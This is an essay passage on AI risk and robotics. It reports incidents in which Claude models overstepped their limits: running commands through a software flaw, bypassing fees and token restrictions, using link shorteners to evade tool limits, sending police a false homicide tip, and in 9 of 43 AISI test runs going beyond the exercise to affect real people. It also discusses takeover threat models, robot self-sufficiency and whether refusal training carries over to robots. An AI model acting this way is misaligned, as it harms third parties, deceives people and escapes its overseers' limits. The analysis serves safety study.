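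Models already do things on the internet that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its model Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web tool. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description.

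Anthropic says that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than others it had reported in July and September. In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an exercise that required Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

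Nine in 43 is 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%, even if the runs were independent. The 21% figure also doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because most users don't ask a model to break into a network with its safeguards off.

These incidents are strong evidence that a model can affect people in ways its makers didn't intend without having a body. They are much weaker evidence of power-seeking. Getting around a fee to reach some data resembles the pattern that worries Carlsmith, in which a system gains access to something because it helps with a task, but gaining access for one task is much less than accumulating power. In its September assessment of other cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic judged Claude's actions misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, though they sometimes tried to stop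 the task. Karnofsky's scenario requires a great deal of coordination and concealment, whereas each of those incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

Anthropic's alignment researchers also describe case studies in which models pursued their own motivation against a user's instructions, for instance by steering a human coworker. These cases show that a model can try to influence people for its own purposes, but not how often it would succeed with wary people.

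### Dependence on people

A better version of the objection is that AI systems can't survive without us. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that AI runs on electricity from power plants that people operate. An AI that suddenly killed everyone would probably doom itself too.

*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly concludes that an AI would first need robots that build more robots, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The essay suggests that this might take only about a year, but that the robot economy would have to grow to roughly the size of the world economy, which would be hard to hide.

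Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has tried to define this dependence in a way that people can forecast. In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with their machines and factories, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to maintain power plants, repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make chips from them. Eventually they would need new science to get around shortages. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

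The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in a conversation with Cotra titled *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, gives that less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree partly about whether robots are held back by their bodies or by the systems that control them. Cotra leans toward the control systems. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks robot hands are nowhere near as good as human ones, and that durability is an even bigger problem. A human body can work for decades, while a robot with a motor that wears out after a week is not worth buying for most jobs. He cites a company whose simple delivery robots already worked well six years earlier. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

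They also disagree about tacit knowledge, meaning skill that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general system could work out the rest by trial and error.

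The 2026 robot results support Cotra on one point, because the gap between GPT-5.5 and Astra on RoboDojo suggests that control can improve quickly while the arms stay the same. But those experiments provide almost no evidence about whether a robot can work for ten years. Motors overheated during Astra's real-world trials, which is a small example of what Lee has in mind. No current experiment settles whether Cotra or Lee is right.

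A milestone short of complete self-sufficiency may matter more. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees. If that number fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, willing or coerced helpers might be enough. They wouldn't all need expertise, because an AI could direct them through cameras and earpieces. Lee accepts that this arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would require tens of millions of people, since someone has to be present at each mine, forest and telephone pole.

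Dependence on people is therefore a good argument that AI systems couldn't kill everyone soon without endangering themselves, but a weaker argument that they couldn't take control. Rulers have long depended on farmers for food without being governed by them, and Cotra thinks AI systems could hold power while still relying on people for important physical work.

### Robots that build robots

If robots could do all physical work, they could also build more robots, and their number might grow very quickly. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, concludes from American industrial data that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026).

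The estimate relies on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. For example, making steel takes ore, electricity and machinery, and making the machinery takes steel. Binder uses these figures to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labour were free. According to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a summary of an interview with him, the result holds even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

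In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder considers several ways to go faster, such as building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and using more labour-intensive methods, which would make sense if labour cost nothing. He also looks at American tables going back to 1947 and lets each product use the cheapest method from any period. His central estimate is then a maximum growth rate, r, of between 1 and 2 per year. With continuous growth,

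doubling time = ln 2 / r

so the economy would double every 8.3 months at the lower rate and every 4.2 months at the higher one.

These are estimates of what would be possible, and critics have focused on what they leave out. One reader, commenting on Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026), says that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Another reader, commenting on *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, suggests that advanced chip production could be a bottleneck but doubts that it would prevent fairly fast growth. This reader also distinguishes how fast today's factories could grow from how fast an economy could grow if its factories were designed for growth. Binder estimates the second rate, so a slower period of conversion would come first. Even if labour were free, land, energy and raw materials would still be scarce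 and their prices would rise, though Binder argues that scarce materials are not a hard barrier.

Current production is much slower. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types. One component, the high-precision reducer (a set of gears that turns a motor's fast rotation into slow, strong movement), limits humanoid production to roughly 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times current output, which must therefore be around 17,000. A thirtyfold increase takes almost five doublings:

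log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9

Humanoid production would take about 15 years to reach the limit if it doubled every three years, or about five if it doubled every year. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

Binder's growth rates apply only once machines can do nearly all the work, so they can't be used to predict when that will happen. Robot trials are more useful for that question, and success in messy physical environments is more informative about it than about any other part of alignment risk. The most relevant successes would be in mining, construction and repair, over months instead of minutes. A robot that makes beds in 30 homes is progress toward this, but a robot that could replace its own worn-out elbow would be greater progress.

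### Why trained controllers matter

A model can act through a robot without learning to move the robot's joints. Berman and colleagues write that it needs "only access to a competent controller". Walking controllers are already available for most commercial four-legged robots, so a language model only has to choose a speed and a direction. Berman and colleagues conclude that tests of a model by itself will understate what it can do once someone connects it to a robot.

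This weakens the link between generality in one system and danger. A language model with no motor skill and a walking policy with no knowledge of the world could each look harmless when tested separately, but together they could carry out a plan. Carlsmith allows for this when he says that a system with advanced capability can consist of many smaller systems interacting.

It also means that safety depends partly on who or what can give a controller orders. A developer could test a model with every controller it will use, and an operator could limit the commands the model can send and keep a stop switch that it can't reach. These measures would help even if nobody could tell what the model's aims were. They would be less useful if the model could access other robots over the internet, so the incidents on real websites are relevant to robot safety too.

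### Harm from narrow machines

A machine can kill people without having any broad understanding. A factory arm can crush a worker who steps into its path, and a car can hit someone its sensors missed. Racing drones that beat human champions can't discuss what they are doing, but similar flying skill would be useful in a weapon.

Most of this harm falls outside alignment risk. If an autonomous weapon attacks the people its operators chose, the harm comes from the operators' intentions. If it attacks the wrong people because its vision system misidentified them, the harm is an accident. If its designers rewarded it for hitting targets without properly accounting for bystanders, and it learned to ignore bystanders, its objective is at fault and the behaviour is misaligned in Carlsmith's sense. Even then, a weapon without strategic awareness would not plan to stop its operators from switching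 it off.

Carlsmith thinks harm from systems that don't seek power is easier to contain because it is limited by the power they already have. That limit is low for a household robot, but a large fleet of armed drones could kill thousands of people, so harm that is easier to contain could still be severe. The remedies also differ from those for power-seeking systems. Limits on force and speed, good sensors and human approval for attacks can all reduce the harm from narrow machines, and none requires knowing whether the machine is generally intelligent.

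### Whether safe behaviour carries over to robots

Companies train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with text examples. A model that refuses reliably in conversation might still act dangerously when it controls a robot.

Harm is harder to recognise in a movement than in a sentence. An instruction to hurt someone is easy to identify, but whether an instruction to move a hand 20 centimetres forward is harmful depends on what the hand is holding and who is standing there. Acting safely therefore takes good spatial judgement as well as good aims. In Berman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 misjudged the position of a bin, and the robot dog caught its leg on the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres before people stopped the robot. Nothing suggests that this was deliberate.

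Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot test of Astra because of unsafe commands, which raise the same problem. When a model is this clumsy, it is hard to learn anything about its aims from the damage it does.

Incompetence can also hide a weakness in safety training. Suppose a model agrees to 5% of harmful requests, and that it carries out whatever it attempts as often as GPT-5.5 or Astra succeeded on RoboDojo:

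P(harm) = P(model agrees) × P(it succeeds)

GPT-5.5's success rate: 0.05 × 0.0088 ≈ 0.0004, or about 1 request in 2,300

Astra's success rate: 0.05 × 0.2248 ≈ 0.011, or about 1 request in 89

The 5% is invented, and harmful tasks may be easier or harder than those on RoboDojo. But in this example the danger rises 25-fold even though the model refuses just as often. A good safety record with a clumsy robot is therefore weak evidence that a skilful one would be safe, and testers should count the harmful tasks a model attempts as well as those it completes.

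A model may also treat a real robot as if it were simulated. Researchers test robot control largely in simulators, where nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's September assessment gives some reason to doubt that a model would become more careful once it knew its actions were real. Anthropic's researchers edited a record of one of the cybersecurity incidents to give Claude Mythos 5 more reason to think its surroundings were real. The model then acknowledged a greater possibility of real-world harm but still took offensive actions. This was a computer-security task, so it is only indirect evidence about robots.

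Training on robot data can make a model forget how to answer simple questions about pictures, and it could plausibly also erase a habit of refusing. A policy that outputs only movements can't explain an objection in words, and unless its training included examples of refusing, it may have no way to decline. The methods that protect a model's other knowledge during robot training might protect this habit too, but developers would need to check.

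A direct test would give one model the same requests in three settings: as text, with a simulated robot, and with a real robot surrounded by dummies and harmless objects. Researchers would record whether the model refused, tried or succeeded in each setting. They should include ordinary requests, because a robot that refuses to cut vegetables isn't safe in any useful sense. If the model refused less often in simulation than in text, its safety training had not carried over to physical action. If refusals dropped only with the real robot, the change of surroundings would be a likelier cause, and that would be a serious reason for caution about relying on simulated tests.

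### Where a body makes a difference

The table below rates how much each ability contributes to several kinds of harm. The last column covers access to robots or other machines, including through a trained controller. The ratings are rough judgements, and the row on taking control assumes that Karnofsky is right about how much AI systems could do through people and money.

| Kind of harm | Strategic awareness | Software skill | Persuasion | Physical skill | A body is |
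|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended actions on websites | Not required | Required | Not required | Not required | Irrelevant |
| Sabotage of AI research or safety tests | Helpful | Required | Helpful | Not required | Irrelevant |
| Gaining money, servers and human helpers | Required | Required | Required | Not required | Irrelevant |
| Taking control while people still maintain the machines | Required | Required | Required | Helpful | Helpful |
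| Surviving and growing without people | Required | Required | Helpful | Required | Needed |
| Accidents with cars or household robots | Not required | Not required | Not required | Some | Needed |
| Autonomous weapons that attack the wrong people | Not required | Not required | Not required | Some | Needed |
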